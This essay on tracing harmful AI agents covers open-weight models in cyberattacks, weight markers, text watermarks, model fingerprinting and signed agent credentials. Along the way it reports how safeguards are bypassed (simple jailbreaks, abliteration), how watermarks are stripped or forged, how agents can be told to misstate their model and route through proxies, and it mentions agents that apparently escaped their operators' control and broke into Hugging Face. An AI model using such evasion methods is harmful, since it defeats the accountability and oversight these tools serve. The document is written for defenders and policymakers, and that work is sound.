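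Downloadable models lag hosted ones by only a few months, so evidence that criminals depend on hosted models goes out of date quickly. The espionage campaign became public in November 2025, so it ran on a model no newer than that. By June 2026, GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, got as far as the November 2025 model Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders, but a group repeating the campaign in mid-2026 could plausibly have used a model running on its own machines.

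Attackers still have a reason to want the newest model, because defenders use it too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before malicious actors had a comparable model. Where defenders have fixed those flaws, an attacker with an older model has fewer left to find. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

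However, an anonymous criminal can't use the best hosted models for hacking, because OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable models to find and exploit flaws. The fairer comparison is therefore between an open-weight model and what a provider lets strangers do. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks is consistent with this result. GLM-5.3 was also not much weaker than the restricted Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within chance. An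 open-weight model may already be the most useful one available to an unvetted person who wants to hack.

Other harms need much less capability. The small open-weight models that Chocron and colleagues tested, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, fit on a single 96-gigabyte graphics card. A model of that size could surely demand money from a woman forty times in a week.

Price and hardware support the hosted-dependence argument, at least for the larger models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* says that running the full GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power. The Flash version has 320 billion parameters and would need about 160 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte per parameter, so two cards like the one above could barely hold it. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure said that GLM-5.2 runs on four "Sparks", apparently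 Nvidia's small desktop machines. Renting is easier and often cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Many operators who leave the closed models will therefore probably rent an open one, and their calls will still pass through a provider's logs.

The claim that harmful agents will stay on hosted models is plausible for careless operators and for those who need the strongest model they can get, but weak for scams and harassment. Tracing will also weaken it. An operator can avoid refusals by renting an open-weight model, but avoiding the logs requires a private machine, so malicious operators will have more reason to use one as providers answer tracing requests more often.

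### What a tracer can still follow

A developer can build a marker into the weights that shows up in the model's answers to chosen probes. The marker can identify the model but not the person running it, because everyone who downloads the weights gets the same marker. To trace a copy to a person, the developer would have to give each recipient a slightly different version and keep a list of who received which. Even then, the list would name only the first recipient of each copy. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, for example, which lets people pass copies on. Two recipients could also find the differences by comparing their copies.

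The marker also has to survive whatever the operator does to the model. Safety training is a rough comparison, since developers build that into the weights too, and AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Anthropic did so with GLM-5.3 using abliteration, an edit to the weights that removes refusals. Tom's Hardware reports that the model then refused only 6% of harmful requests, and the Flash version 14%, while Kumari notes that the edited model could still do most of its normal work. A secret marker should be somewhat harder to remove because the operator may not know which probe to test, whereas anyone can check whether refusals are gone by asking a forbidden question. However, the operator of a private model controls everything that leaves the machine and can have a second model reword it. Markers in weights are therefore most likely to work on people who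 run a model exactly as they downloaded it.

Ordinary records often lead further along the chain than a marker does. For the debt messages, the payment record is probably the most useful, because it can lead through a bank to a legal person. But that person may be a straw principal, and if an agent only harasses people, there is no payment to trace.

If the messages link to a website, the domain registration and hosting bill lead to the person whose account was used to set up the site, who may be the operator, a contractor or the victim of a stolen login. Network records may lead to a rented server running the model, and the rental company's customer file then connects the agent software to an account and a payer. None of these records shows what the payer allowed the agent to do, so police would need the agent's own logs for that.

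A planted signal can also be useful without a model provider, because a self-hosted agent still uses other people's services. If the woman's reply links to a page that nobody else knows about and the agent opens it, the page's server records the address and the time. If the agent looks up an unusual reference code with a commercial search engine, the search company may have a log of the query and the account or address that sent it. The operator can avoid being traced this way by giving the agent no web access or by routing its traffic through a proxy. With a proxy, the evidence leads only to the proxy service, which may or may not know its customer.

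Investigators have to piece such records together separately for each case. This is the slowest way to trace an agent, but the hardest cases depend on it because a self-hosted agent can't be traced quickly through a provider.

Legal duties on hosting companies could speed up tracing. Governments already regulate who may rent computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, the US Department of Commerce recently tightened its rules on how data centres lend capacity to Chinese entities, with the aim of limiting who can develop advanced models. A tracing rule would instead require companies to verify who rents their larger machines, record which customer held which machine and address at what time, and answer authorised requests. They would not need to read anyone's prompts. Such a rule would identify the account and perhaps the legal person behind it, but only in countries that adopt it and only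 for operators whose model is too large to run on a machine at home. If the operator used a stolen cloud account, the records would identify the victim of the theft instead.

### Traceability as a reason to restrict open weights

Some people conclude that developers shouldn't release the weights of highly capable models at all, mainly because of the risk of misuse in general. AISI points out that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and calls the resulting risk irreversible. The developer also loses the ability to connect each call to an account, which it has when no one else runs the model.

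A restriction on future releases would do little for the woman with the debt messages, because models that can write such messages are already on many private disks. It might help with serious hacking, where the newest model matters more. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a restriction in the US or Britain would not bind their developers unless China agreed to something similar. Z.ai has still shown some caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make copies on private machines any easier to trace once the weights are out.

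Without open-weight models, defenders would also lose a useful tool. Hosted models blocked Hugging Face's forensic work, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which it noted also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. It advises other companies to have a capable model ready to run themselves before an incident. Defenders give up little quality by doing this. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a comparison on threat-detection tasks, the best open-weight and best closed models differed by at most 0.04 on each measure. The typical closed model was still better at the later stages, such as writing detection rules, where the median was 0.88 for closed models and 0.80 for open-weight ones.

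Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could solve the refusal problem by giving verified incident responders wider access, but the confidentiality problem would remain because responders would still have to send their evidence to an outside company. In this case the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI, so a victim using OpenAI's models for forensic work would have sent the evidence to the operator it was trying to identify.

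Other users have similar reasons to want the weights. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, a model that no provider can change or withdraw, and safety research that needs access to the parameters, including some of AISI's own. Given these benefits, traceability alone is a weak reason to restrict the weights, because older and smaller models can already cause many of the harms that most need tracing. The main reason to keep the most capable models closed is the harm people could do with them, and easier tracing would be a side benefit.

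## Recognising which model or product wrote something

An investigator without logs may still be able to use an agent's writing to support an authorship claim, a claim about which model or product produced it. Three kinds of evidence can support one: open markers, such as a line at the end of a code change that names the tool; hidden watermarks; and fingerprints, which are patterns characteristic of a model or product.

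### Markers and habits in code

Programming agents are the easiest case to study because much of their work is public. Developers propose changes to a shared project through a pull request, which contains the new code, a description and one or more commits (saved sets of changes, each with a short message). Some agents open pull requests from their own accounts. Others run on a developer's computer and submit under the developer's name, so the account doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

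Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, tested whether the contents of a pull request can identify the agent that wrote it. The data were 33,580 pull requests from five agents and 6,618 that the dataset lists as human. AgenTag first deletes the open markers, including trailers (closing lines such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude"), links to the tool's website, template text and any remaining mention of the tool's name. It then converts the description, commit messages and code into numbers, adds 41 measurements such as the length of the title, and trains a small network to place pull requests by the same agent close together. It attributes a new pull request to the agent whose average position is nearest.

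Ghaleb reports accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of pull requests labelled as an agent's that really are) with recall (the share of that agent's pull requests that the tool finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a tool labels 100 pull requests as Devin's, gets 90 right and misses another 30 that Devin wrote, its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.82. AgenTag's F1 is 0.96 when each agent counts in proportion to its pull requests and 0.84 when all five count equally. The first figure is higher because nearly two-thirds of the agents' pull requests come from OpenAI's Codex, which is easy to recognise.

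Almost all of the signal for identifying which agent wrote a pull request is in the wording of its description and commit messages. On a sample balanced across agents, descriptions and commit messages together scored 0.89, while code alone scored 0.59. Adding code to everything else did not help, and three other ways of representing the code did no better. GitHub Copilot opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and half of Codex's commit messages were about 35 characters or shorter. Researchers who identify human programmers usually rely on coding style, so their methods may not carry over to agents. That would make it harder for a victim who has recovered a malicious program, but no description of it, to identify the agent that wrote it.

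The next table shows how much the open markers matter when AgenTag uses only the descriptions and commit messages.

| Agent | Pull requests | F1 with markers | F1 without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.717 | 0.446 |

Removing the markers barely changes the scores for Codex and Copilot, but Claude Code's drops to 0.446. This is partly because the dataset's compilers used trailers to find Claude Code's pull requests, so a tool that can read the trailer is partly being given the answer. Ghaleb therefore treats 0.446 as the fairer estimate, though it rests on only 458 examples. Anyone who wants to hide Claude Code's involvement can turn off the trailer with one line of configuration, and anyone can type the trailer into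 a change that no agent touched.

Markers can mislead researchers too. Ghaleb's earlier *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reported an F1 of 97.2% on the same five agents and named multi-line commit messages as the main sign of Codex. AgenTag corrects this, reporting that Codex stands out for its brevity. Trailers had made other agents' short messages look longer. Once Ghaleb removed them, Copilot's share of multi-line messages fell from 55% to 2%.

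Telling agents from people is somewhat harder. AgenTag scores 0.89 with all its information and 0.85 with only the title and description. The human examples came from more popular projects, so Ghaleb also compared people and agents within the same projects and tested the tool on projects it had not seen. The score from the title and description was then 0.81, so most of the difference between the two groups seems to come from the author rather than the project.

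### How a text watermark works

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates it has scored. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a common design in which the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, then slightly raises the scores of the green ones. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens.

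Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. An unmarked text of 200 tokens will have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. If a text has 130, its score is

z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2,

which an unmarked text would reach less than once in 50,000 tries. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% needs a score of only about 2.33, or 117 green tokens.

A watermark that slightly shifts a model's word choices can decide between two equally good words, but it has no effect when the next token is almost certain, as in a formula. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, OpenAI's detector for its textGrain watermark, set to a 1% false-positive rate, found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology. It did much worse on mathematics.

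Text watermarks are spreading because the EU's AI Act has required machine-readable marks on AI output since August 2026, with a grace period until December for systems already on the market. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, reports that Anthropic has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and now marks Claude's output worldwide. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* adds that the marking covers new models released after 2 August, with older ones to follow. OpenAI is marking eligible ChatGPT and Codex text only in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

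These arrangements would do little for the woman with the forty debt messages. OpenAI leaves the watermark off by default for developers who build on its models, and someone who builds an agent to harass people has no reason to turn it on. The EU code does not require watermarks on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, which probably includes most of her messages. The code also asks for digitally signed metadata, but only in formats that can hold it, and ChannelNews' *AI Act* points out that converting or republishing a file can strip it. She couldn't check for a watermark herself either, because OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations.

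### Removing and forging the mark

Editing weakens a watermark quickly. If each token's colour depends on the token before it, replacing one token also removes the next token's bias toward green. Replacing a random quarter of the tokens in the example removes the bias from about 44% of them. The expected number of green tokens then falls from 130 to about 117, right at the detection threshold. OpenAI saw a steeper fall with its own watermark on 400-token passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

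An operator can remove a watermark without special tools. Li and colleagues compared attacks on six families of watermark. On one of their main datasets, a specialised attack removed the most marks, but asking a language model to rewrite the whole passage worked best when the text also had to remain good. The absence of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model did not write something.

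Forgery is more worrying for tracing because it directs investigators to the wrong company. The forger collects marked text, works out which tokens the key favours, and writes new text that favours them too. *DITTO* (2025) does this by training one model on another's marked output, so a detector would attribute fake news from the first model to the second. In tests by Li and colleagues, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of texts from one forgery method, though only 47% to 64% also passed a quality check. That method needs the scores the victim's model gives to candidate tokens, which a provider can withhold.

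Withholding the scores does not prevent forgery. *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to forge a watermark using only 100 human texts paired with watermarked paraphrases. Against one scheme, 62% of the model's texts fooled the detector while keeping their meaning, compared with 6% for an earlier method trained on 10,000 examples. The tests targeted an 8-billion-parameter open model with published watermark designs, so the figures don't show how easily someone could forge Anthropic's or OpenAI's mark. But the attack needs so few examples that a provider can't rely on customers being unable to collect them.

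A provider that still has its logs can expose a forged watermark by searching them for the message, which should be there if its model wrote it. The search can also show that the model only reworded the message. If an operator has ChatGPT polish messages from a private model, the watermark correctly leads to OpenAI even though another model planned the harassment. The same watermark would appear on a letter that a person wrote and then asked ChatGPT to reword.

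### Asking the agent questions

Asking a model to identify itself works badly. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models to identify themselves ten times each and got the exact name in only 20 of 250 answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini every time. The attacking agents that Pasquini and colleagues lured into decoy services were more accurate. They gave their true model name in 89% of runs, but 32% of runs included at least one false name. The false names were usually those of retired models, and 13 of the 15 models in the study claimed at some point to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A victim who believed the first name in the log might well contact the wrong provider.

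Yan and colleagues instead use multiple-choice questions with no right answer, because models have stable preferences. They asked four models twenty times each to choose one African animal from six. Kimi K2.6 always chose the lion, and Gemini 3.7 Flash chose it three times. Adding one to every count, to avoid probabilities of zero, gives 21/26 for Kimi and 4/26 for Gemini, so Kimi is about five times as likely to answer "lion". When asked to choose a playing piece for a board game, Kimi always chose the car and Gemini never did, which gives a ratio of 21 by the same method. An agent that answers "lion" and "car" is thus about 110 times as likely to be running on Kimi as on Gemini, if the two were equally likely to begin with.

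With ten such questions, the method identified the right model among 25 in 99.0% of trials. A website would present the questions as a check that visitors must pass, like a CAPTCHA. Yan and colleagues tried this on seven models in each of four agent programs, and all the agents answered. The method identified the model 94.1% of the time from ten answers and 99.7% from thirty. The weakest result from ten answers was 67.1%, for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, which includes a warning to the model not to trust outside content. Using thirty answers raised that to 96.5%.

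Yan and colleagues present this as a danger, because a hostile website could choose attacks that suit the model. An investigator could use it too, perhaps by putting the questions in front of a page that the debt collector's agent tries to open. The operator could have the agent refuse the questions or answer them at random.

When an agent is told to give a false model name, its writing style is better evidence of the model than the name it declares. When Pasquini and colleagues gave agents this instruction, the declared name was correct in 8% of runs, down from 95%, but writing style still identified the model in 77%. That test covered six models. In their main tests, which covered 15, writing style alone was right only 36% to 54% of the time, so it is useful only as a fallback.

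A decoy can also help identify the harness, the program around the model, by how it behaves. In one study, the decoy kept a request waiting for 150 seconds to see when the harness gave up, and planted passwords that some harnesses hide from their models. This method identified the right harness in 92% of runs, though there were only four to choose from. Most harnesses can run models from many companies, so recognising the harness often leaves the provider unknown.

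### Unknown, updated and imitated models

A tool built to recognise 25 models, and required to choose one of them, will attribute text from a 26th to whichever of the 25 is most similar. Researchers call this the open-set problem. It would have arisen in the Hugging Face intrusion, because no outsider's tool could have included OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often this goes wrong in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* Their method gives a coding agent small tasks and observes its behaviour, such as whether it checks its edits and what it does when a test contradicts its instructions. It identified the correct model in 91% to 99% of cases when its list included all 24 models. They then shortened the list to 16 models and ran the final test with four of the eight they had removed. An older method, LLMmap, wrongly attributed 90% to 100% of the samples from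 those four to models on the list. The new method did so for 12% to 15%, but it correctly named only 71% to 76% of samples from models on the list. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its detector was developed using the other four removed models and LLMmap's was not.

Other methods have the same trade-off. With 20 known models and five unknown ones, the multiple-choice method rejected 89.9% of samples from the unknown models and named the correct model for 94.7% of samples from the known ones. AgenTag can also flag an unfamiliar agent. Given one pull request from a known agent and one from an unknown agent, it rates the known agent's as more familiar about 84% of the time. Ghaleb recommends using these flags to choose which pull requests a person should look at.

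Fingerprints also go out of date. Ghaleb trained AgenTag on the earliest 70% of a set of pull requests covering about seven months to July 2025, then tested it on the rest. The F1 scores on those later pull requests were only 0.43 for Claude Code, 0.65 for Cursor and 0.71 for Devin. These products have changed a good deal since then, so even a habit as distinctive as Copilot's "Initial plan" may have disappeared.

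A change of harness can reduce accuracy more than the passage of time. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) identified the models behind web-browsing agents from their clicks and timing with an F1 of up to 96%, but accuracy fell to near chance when the fingerprints were applied to a different harness. Training on several harnesses together brought it back to between 74% and 81%. A tracer who doesn't know the harness should therefore give less weight to accuracy figures from tests that used only one. Adding a new model to the multiple-choice method costs about $5 to $17, so it is cheap to keep up with public releases, though not with models that an operator has modified in private.

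Operators can also make their model imitate another. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes a way to tune a model until its answers match another model's fingerprint. The tuned models consistently passed four identification tests across three model families while remaining useful, though the experiments did not include the largest models. The paper is about companies that sell a cheap model as an expensive one, but an operator could use the same method to direct suspicion at another provider. An easier method is to tell the agent to write plainly, like a person. Ghaleb expects this to reduce accuracy but did not test it.

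### From a model to an account

Identifying the model that wrote something, even with certainty, leaves most of the tracing undone. If ten million accounts were spread evenly over 25 models, 400,000 accounts would remain, and more accurate fingerprinting could not reduce that number. Many companies may host an open-weight model, so identifying the model may not even identify a provider. Markers that a developer builds into the weights have the same limitation.

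A provider could close this gap by giving each customer a different watermark. Wang and colleagues mention research on watermarks that carry longer messages, and about 20 bits could number a million accounts. However, a short text may not have room for them, and a forger who collected one customer's marked text might be able to frame that customer. Anyone with the detector could also link everything a customer had written with the model. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark and does not reveal the user. The company says that a watermark does not establish ownership or responsibility.

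### Where authorship claims help

Investigators can use an authorship claim to decide which provider to ask first. In the earlier example of a canary that matched in two independent searches, the match was only about 61% likely to be right if the authority thought there was a one in ten chance that the provider hosted the agent. If a fingerprint raised that chance to nine in ten, the match would be about 93% likely to be right. Other providers' customers would also avoid a search. If the fingerprint points to the wrong provider, the authority loses some time, but nobody should lose an account, because a fingerprint alone doesn't identify a customer.

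Customers can use the same methods to check that a service runs the model it advertises, and Wang and colleagues designed theirs for this purpose. A customer chooses the tasks and controls the agent program, so they are much better placed to identify the model than a victim is.

Authorship claims are also useful for measuring how much code agents write, because errors about individual pull requests matter less in a total. Suppose a detector finds 85% of agents' pull requests and wrongly flags 15% of people's, and it flags 29% of a project's pull requests. The agents' share is then about

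(0.29 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15) = 20%.

This correction works only if somebody has recently measured the two error rates on similar projects.

Of the 6,618 supposedly human pull requests in Ghaleb's data, 334 (5.0%) contained an explicit sign that an AI tool had helped, so studies that rely on the account name are counting some agents' work as human. AgenTag rated 10.5% of these pull requests as more likely to be an agent's than a person's. Ghaleb treats that as an upper bound, but the true share could be higher, because the tool was trained on data that counted undisclosed agent work as human and may have learned to classify some of it that way.

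The same detector would be a poor basis for punishing anyone. If a project that bans AI tools ran it on 1,000 human-written pull requests, a 15% false-positive rate would mean 150 wrong accusations.

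## Declared and signed agent identities

An operator can also have an agent identify itself whenever it contacts someone. If the identification is true, it would spare a tracer most of the work described so far.

Any program that requests a web page can name itself in a header called User-Agent, but nobody checks the name. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) ran two websites in autumn 2026 and asked AI services questions about the sites' pages. They put a tag for each service in the page addresses, so they knew which service was fetching whatever name it gave. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers gave their real names. xAI's sent the header of an ordinary browser on a Mac, made a median of six requests per question, and used more than a thousand networks. When the researchers checked 100 of its requests by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, so a website could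 easily have mistaken the rest for human visitors.

Programs can also use someone else's name. In Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace*, Jon Roberts of the publisher People Inc. said that scrapers the company blocks come back anonymously, then posing as humans, then as Google's crawler, and finally through people's home connections. A declared name is therefore useful only if the receiving site can check it.

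### One signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets automated programs sign their web requests. Its September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

Suppose a debt-collection agency wants its agent to send messages through a messaging platform's web form. The agency first generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check them. The public key goes in a directory, a short file at a fixed address on the agency's domain.

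When the agent sends a request, its software adds three headers. Signature-Agent gives the agency's web address. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's creation and expiry times, and an identifier computed from the public key. Signature holds the result of applying the private key to those parts.

The platform reads the address and downloads the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy. It picks the key that matches the identifier, reassembles the covered parts from the request it received, and tests the signature. If anyone has changed a covered part, the test fails. The platform can also be unable to decide, for instance because the directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as neither genuine nor forged.

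The platform should store each key with the address that published it. If it stored only the keys, an impostor could sign with a key the platform had stored from another site while naming the agency's address. The platform would then blame the agency, which could neither notice nor stop the impersonation.

After a successful check, the platform has a verified address that it can log, limit or block. The agency can replace its key without losing this identity, because the address stays the same.

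### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who held a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request, but the sender may be someone else. The draft requires the signature to cover the name of the receiving site and the Signature-Agent entry, but not the page or the content. Anyone who copies a signature that covers only the required parts can reuse it on the same site, with different content, until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The signer also supplies the creation time, so it doesn't prove when the signature was made. A site that wants proof that the agent currently controls the key can ask it to sign a fresh random value.

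If the platform's users complain about forty demands for money, the signatures show that the requests named the agency, but not that the agency's software wrote the demands, unless the agent also signed a digest of the content.

The signature doesn't show who holds the key either. A thief who copies the key can make signatures identical to the agency's, so signing does not solve the problem of stolen accounts. The draft has no way to revoke a key. The agency can remove it from the directory, but sites may keep accepting it until their saved copies expire, which takes a day with the settings in the draft's example.

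The signature also does not show that the operator permitted the act or that the agent behaved as intended. If a hidden instruction on a web page takes over the agent, its software signs the harmful requests just as it signs the others. The agency whose scheduling fault produced forty messages instead of two would have validly signed all forty.

The signed name may identify only a service such as Browserbase, which signs for all its customers. The draft allows several signatures on one request, so a customer's agent could sign first and the rented browser could then sign both the request and the agent's signature. The website would receive both addresses. The browser's signature would still not show that the agent's operator had authorised the browser to act, and Meunier and Major leave delegation to other documents. They also advise against keys that represent individual people, to protect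 privacy.

Signatures work well against impostors. If Google signed every request from its crawler, a site could reject any unsigned request bearing the crawler's name. Signed requests are also better evidence than ordinary logs, because an outsider can recheck the signatures. A victim should save the key directory along with the request, since key owners remove old keys.

### Permission that travels with the agent

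An agent can show that somebody permitted its act only if its credential names both the agent and the person it acts for. Many agents log in as their user. According to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), the login then looks like an ordinary human one, and the site's logs point to the customer if an order goes wrong.

Under OAuth, the standard that lets one app read another app's calendar, a service gives the app a token, a limited pass that replaces the password. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a post on a small security blog, points out that an OAuth extension published in January 2020 lets one token name both the human who delegated and the actor working for them. A log could then record both the agent that sent a message and the person it acted for. The post says most agent software doesn't use the extension.

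Envoy, from the identity company Descope, shows how such a credential might work for consumers. A shop can let an agent browse and place orders but not change payment methods. An agent that finds a flight overnight can hold the fare until the customer approves the purchase by phone in the morning. The token is bound to the agent's key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Envoy supports a draft called the Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta and Sierra published in October 2026. These details come from a product announcement, so they describe the design and not how well it works.

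In a November webinar, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank listed what a useful grant of authority has to record: the person represented, whoever gave the permission, the actor, the permitted acts and their limits, whether the permission is still valid, and whether the actor may pass it on. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports her assessment that existing government systems are strong at authenticating the person who approves an act, only partly able to establish whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Checking that a specific act falls within an agent's authority is still "to be built".

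The debt-collection agency needs that last check. The platform would have refused 38 of the 40 messages if the agency's grant had stated a limit of two a week and the platform had enforced it.

### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose a traveller lets an agent book a flight for up to €400, and this agent asks another company's agent to find and hold a seat. Each agent should pass on no more permission than it received. If P₀ is the set of acts the traveller permits and P₁, P₂ and so on are the sets passed along the chain, the rule is

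P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Pₙ.

The airline sees only the last set, Pₙ. If the second agent presents an ordinary token for purchases of up to €4,000, the airline can't tell from it that this exceeds the traveller's grant. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual draft from August, explains that the rule against widening often exists only in the token issuer's policy, where other parties can't verify it. The problem is harder between companies that have no prior agreement.

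Even a chain that obeys the rule can exceed the original limit. If the first agent gives each of two helpers the full €400 allowance, neither grant exceeds the traveller's, but the helpers can spend €800 between them. Someone has to keep a running total, but perhaps nobody in the chain sees every payment.

### Identifiers and the state of the standards

A site can use these credentials only if it knows what they describe. Chan and colleagues proposed agent IDs, which would identify a particular agent instance and link to certified information about it, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has. The ID could also lead to a legal person, as a number plate leads to a car's owner, without making the name public. For example, an internet phone call made by an agent could carry a tag for the person controlling it. Chan and colleagues note that IDs are useful only if other parties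 recognise them, whereas tools for supervising agents or undoing their actions are useful even to the first company that adopts them.

Certificates can also go out of date. In a webinar covered by Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, John Fiske, chair of a digital identity risk group at the Kantara Initiative, warned of "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change but its permissions don't. For example, an operator could replace an agent's model after certifying the agent.

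Later proposals try to certify less. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card*, a May 2026 draft, describes a small file in which an agent service states its identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. The service writes these statements itself, and a valid signature does not show that the stated purpose is true. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposed a framework in November that also deals with the people behind the agents. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes their example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client guesses at bank passwords through Ezra, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. The framework would let sites tell an agent's users apart without always learning their names.

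In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) surveyed the standards in April and judged how well ten documents serve agents. The table gives their verdicts on the five technical protocols.

| Standard | What it does | Verdict | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIMSE/SPIFFE | Gives running programs short-lived credentials | Available | Covers identity but not permission |
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a user grant an app limited access | Partial | Can't express chains of several agents |
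| MCP | Connects models to tools | Partial | Leaves identity out by design |
| A2A | Lets agents discover one another | Partial | Gaps in token lifetime, scope and consent |
| SAML | Lets people sign in once for many services | Fails | Assumes a human at a browser |

Web Bot Auth is not among the ten. The pattern matches the limits of a signature, since the only protocol they call production-ready authenticates a program but gives no assurance about what it will do next. They also doubt that asking a human to approve each sensitive step, as Envoy does, can keep up with agents.

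The survey identifies five gaps: checking that an agent's acts match what its user meant, accountability in chains of delegation, the integrity of an agent's identity, opaque and weakly enforced governance, and the cost of keeping these systems running. Otsuka and colleagues argue that more engineering alone will not close them. This is convincing for intent, because no token can list everything a user would object to, but less convincing for delegation chains, where the property to check is well defined and the main obstacle is getting companies to agree on a format.

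Standards bodies had not settled these questions by late 2026. Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) describes a series of autumn meetings at which the OAuth group asked whether its old assumptions still hold for agents, and cautions that the proposals are not yet accepted standards. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups jointly discussed what a client identifier identifies. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that people have been imprecise about whether the identifier refers to a piece of software or one running copy of it.

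The same meeting included an exploratory session on AUDIT, a proposed working group on records of delegation. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had requested a session in May, but the IETF declined the request in July. The IETF's November agenda allotted half an hour to the group's scope and charter and ruled out presentations of draft solutions, so the session could not have produced a standard. The idea for the group comes from a May draft, IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), which proposes records that would let an auditor reconstruct the whole chain from the user's intent to the final act. A tracer could answer most questions about permission from such records if every party in the chain kept them and handed them over.

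Official work is at a similar stage. NIST received about 650 responses to its concept paper on agent identity. NIST is still looking for baseline requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, scheduled its new group's first in-person meeting for 30 November.

### Will bad actors register?

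The obvious objection to signed identities is that they are voluntary. Meunier and Major accept this. Their draft lets each client choose whether to sign and is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

One objection to signed identifiers is that they don't catch the people whom tracers most want to find. Someone who plans to harass people has good reason not to sign, since a signature would give the platform a fixed address to block. Harmful agents will therefore mostly arrive unsigned or under a temporary address, which the draft doesn't try to prevent. A careless debt-collection agency has no such reason to avoid signing, so signatures could still help to identify negligent operators.

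Signing is also unlikely to identify agents that escape their operators' control. Even if OpenAI had signed all its official traffic, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would presumably have sent unsigned requests.

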